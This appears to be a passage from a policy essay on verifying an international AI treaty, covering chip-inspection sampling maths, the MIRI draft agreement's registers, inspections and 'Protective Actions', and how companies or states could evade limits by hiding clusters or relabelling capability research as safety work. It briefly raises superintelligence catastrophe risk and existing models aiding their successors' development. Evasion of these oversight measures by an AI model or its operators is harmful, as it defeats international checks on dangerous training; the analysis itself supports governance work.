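Here N is the number of items on the list and n is the number to inspect. d is the number of missing or faulty items the inspector wants to be able to detect, and β is the risk she will accept of finding none of them. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, β is 0.05.

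The chance that any particular missing item is left out of the sample is 1 − n/N. If d items are missing, the chance that all of them are left out is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

Suppose a government has registered 10,000 chips and 100 of them are missing. To have a 95% chance of noticing, inspectors need to look for 10,000 × (1 − 0.05<sup>1/100</sup>), or about 295, of the listed chips. The exact answer is slightly lower, at 294, because each chip that inspectors check leaves fewer to choose from. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the exact method never reduces the sample by more than three items in cases relevant to safeguards.

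| Chips missing out of 10,000 | Chips to inspect for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 |
| 100 | 295 |
| 17 | 1,616 |
| 10 | 2,589 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

Inspectors therefore need to sample far fewer items to detect a large theft than a small one. Nuclear inspectors set d to the number of items a state would have to take to obtain a "significant quantity" of material. A chip inspector would need a similar standard. The table includes 17 because the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would cover any cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100s.

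The calculation also assumes that inspectors choose serial numbers at random after they arrive, and that nobody can bring in chips from another site to fill the gaps. If the owner replaces missing chips with convincing dummies, and an inspector recognises only 80% of them, she needs to check about 369 chips instead of 295. As in Iraq, the sample covers only what is on the list.

### A misused chip stays in its rack

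Checking the stock can reveal that somebody has taken plutonium to make a bomb, but not that somebody has used a chip for a forbidden purpose, because the chip is still there with the right serial number. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 10,000 H100s could carry out 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the most their draft would normally allow for training one AI model, in about 28 hours. Inspectors who came every three months and found all 10,000 chips could easily miss a training run of that size.

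A treaty that limits training therefore needs continuous evidence of what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues suggest combining resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. The operator would also declare its jobs, and inspectors could rerun some of them to see whether the results matched. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

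Inspectors could also make the forbidden use difficult by requiring slow connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, chips had to exchange far more data to train a model than to run a finished one, so slow connections would leave them useful for answering customers but poor at training. Security features built into the chips might eventually allow remote checks, but Scher and colleagues expected it would take another two to five years to develop versions that could resist a hostile state.

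### Who would hold the limit

An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), called for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers also wrote *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their proposed agreement of November 2025 relies less on a powerful central body than the companion draft does, and more on the American and Chinese intelligence services.

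MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues for an agreement on the grounds that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". Many experts put the danger much lower, but Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, which might last decades.

The draft limits the size of each training run. Anyone could do a run of up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations without permission. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, a run would need approval and monitoring, and anything larger would be illegal unless it qualified for an exemption. The upper limit is a hundredth of the reporting threshold in the 2023 American order on AI. It is also below the 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, so developers could no longer train some kinds of model that existed in 2025.

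No country would receive an allowance to divide among its companies, so governments couldn't hand out too many permits, as they did under Europe's early emissions plans. The limit would be the same everywhere, and an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would control it. A technical body could change the limit for 30 days in an emergency, but the Council would have to approve any longer change.

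National governments would still do much of the work. Within 120 days, each would have to find every cluster on its territory with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were. The government would then send the technical body a register of the chips, with serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Broken chips would stay on the register until the technical body had certified their destruction, which would close the gap the AI Diffusion Rule left for chips falsely reported as broken.

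For a training run between the two limits, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. Euratom and the IAEA saved money by sending one person for each job. The United States and China would have to pay for two, which is probably necessary for an agreement between governments that distrust each other. Each would also gather its own intelligence, and the technical body would have to give both governments everything it learned.

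Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but many countries don't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues note that although Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT, the IAEA inspects its nuclear plants under an agreement that includes the United States. They propose a similar agreement for chips.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a conference version of their proposed agreement in July 2026. They still describe it as technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, and concede that the political will to adopt it doesn't exist.

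### When a government shields a company

Scher and colleagues write that gathering chips into declared sites may not give enough assurance if a country deliberately undermines its own search for chips. For example, the US government could protect an American company that secretly trains a forbidden model in an undeclared data centre.

China could find out by using satellites and spies, or by offering asylum to an employee who reported the project. It could also complain formally, and the United States would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the answer didn't convince China, it could ask for a challenge inspection, which would give inspectors access to the suspected site within 24 hours.

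But a challenge inspection needs the agreement of every member of the Executive Council, including the United States, and the draft's voting rules don't exclude a member that is under suspicion. The accused country must also approve the inspectors. A company in Malaysia would have much less protection, because the United States and China could order an inspection there without a Malaysian vote.

The draft also lets countries take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes, when they have credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. These are supposed to be a last resort after measures such as sanctions, but a country may act first and have the Council review its decision afterwards. On paper, China would therefore need American consent to inspect the data centre, but could attack it without consent if it had such evidence.

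Such a threat might deter a small country, but between two nuclear powers it would be so dangerous to carry out that each might doubt the other would do it. Threatening to cut off chips to a Gulf ally raises the same doubt, though with much less at stake. A rule that let an inspection go ahead unless several members opposed it would be more credible, although Washington and Beijing may both be unwilling to give up their vetoes.

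Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes to rely less on governments' reports. At first, the companies that hold the chips would report how they use them to both their own government and an international agency. Later, the hardware would report directly to the agency. A government could no longer protect a company by leaving something out of its reports, unless the government tampered with the hardware. Unregistered chips would remain a problem.

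### Limits by purpose

A treaty could also restrict how compute is used, perhaps by requiring AI companies to devote a minimum share of it to safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single company that initially allocates 50% of its compute to research that makes models more capable, 5% to research that makes them safer, and 45% to customers. In this model, if a regulator accepts an 11.5% reduction in services to customers while the company develops its most advanced models, the safety share can rise to nearly 15% without slowing capability research.

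In the model, this cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 58%, or to 51% if the company does more of the safety work early. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures depend on the scenario's assumptions and aren't estimates of the real risk. Gan also leaves out the problems that make intermediaries difficult, by assuming that the regulator can observe each use of compute and enforce the shares, and that the company has no aims of its own.

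Suppose a company must use 1,500 of its 10,000 chips for safety research, but runs capability research on 500 of those and labels it as safety. The true safety share is 10% instead of 15%, but the number of chips, the hours and the power bill are all correct. Gan accepts that telling safety research from capability research is harder than telling training from ordinary use. Some honest safety research also makes models more capable, so a job may belong in both categories.

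This overlap matters a good deal in Gan's results. He compares two regulators, one who knows how safety research works before fixing the shares and one who doesn't. When safety work has no effect on capability, not knowing adds at most 0.15 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe under the 11.5% limit. When safety work also advances capability, not knowing can add 5.9 points, if customers can use all the compute that capability research eventually frees. So the regulator has most to gain from learning how safety research works when that research also advances capability, but inspectors would find this hard to establish.

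Company accounts don't show how much compute goes to research either. Gan uses financial statements from the AI company Anthropic, which show that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its spending on compute in the first half of 2026. The rest includes research, but also free users and the company's internal use.

Inspectors could read a sample of the jobs. If 50 of 1,000 "safety" jobs are really capability research, then by the sampling formula inspectors need to check 58 for a 95% chance of including at least one. But experts have to judge each job, and their opinion is soft information. If they recognise only half of the disguised jobs, they need to read about 116 for the same chance of catching one. If they also misjudge 5% of the honest jobs, they will on average accuse five or six honest teams and catch about three dishonest ones.

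The MIRI draft partly avoids this difficulty by regulating methods. For training runs between its two limits, inspectors would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, which is easier than judging what the researchers hoped to achieve. The exemptions, however, would still depend on purpose. The technical body could allow larger runs for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, which would give a company a reason to describe a general model as a medical one.

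### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Unlike uranium, a given amount of compute becomes more powerful each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a developer could do with about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations what once took 10<sup>24</sup>. Sixteen H100s, which nobody would have to register, could perform the smaller number of operations in about 27 days, while the larger number would take them two years.

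In reply, they propose restricting the research as well. Governments would ban work on better training methods and more efficient AI chips, and the technical body could lower the limits if progress continued anyway. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to interview and keep track of. They also cite American law, which has restricted the spread of nuclear weapons research since 1946. But they admit that a project with a few researchers and ordinary computers might escape notice, and that counting chips would not reveal it.

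Chips are also more widespread than the equipment for making nuclear fuel. Scher and colleagues answer that a handful of companies control the most advanced steps in making chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory. Existing chips are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect that finding one with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult. Yet a hidden cluster of 100 could reach the upper training limit in about four months. The draft's threshold of 16 chips is therefore much lower than the size that outsiders can reliably detect, and the system depends on national governments and whistleblowers to find clusters between those sizes.

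A single failure might also defeat the purpose of a treaty on superintelligence. The NPT probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues regard even one superintelligence as comparable in danger to a large nuclear war. They say the nuclear precedents show only that governments can agree to such measures, not that the measures would work for AI. That is a fair reply, but it means the record of nuclear inspection offers little reassurance about an AI treaty, which would have to work better.

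The draft also focuses on training new models, but existing models might do dangerous work, including research on their successors. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much, but warned that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, as models improved. Models have improved rapidly for more than a year since then, so that judgement is a weak basis for an agreement negotiated now.

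Finally, countries that keep their chips could leave the agreement and use them. The draft requires a year's notice, during which the departing country must destroy its large clusters or hand them to the other members. A government that has decided to build superintelligence is unlikely to do either. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, but left these out of the draft.
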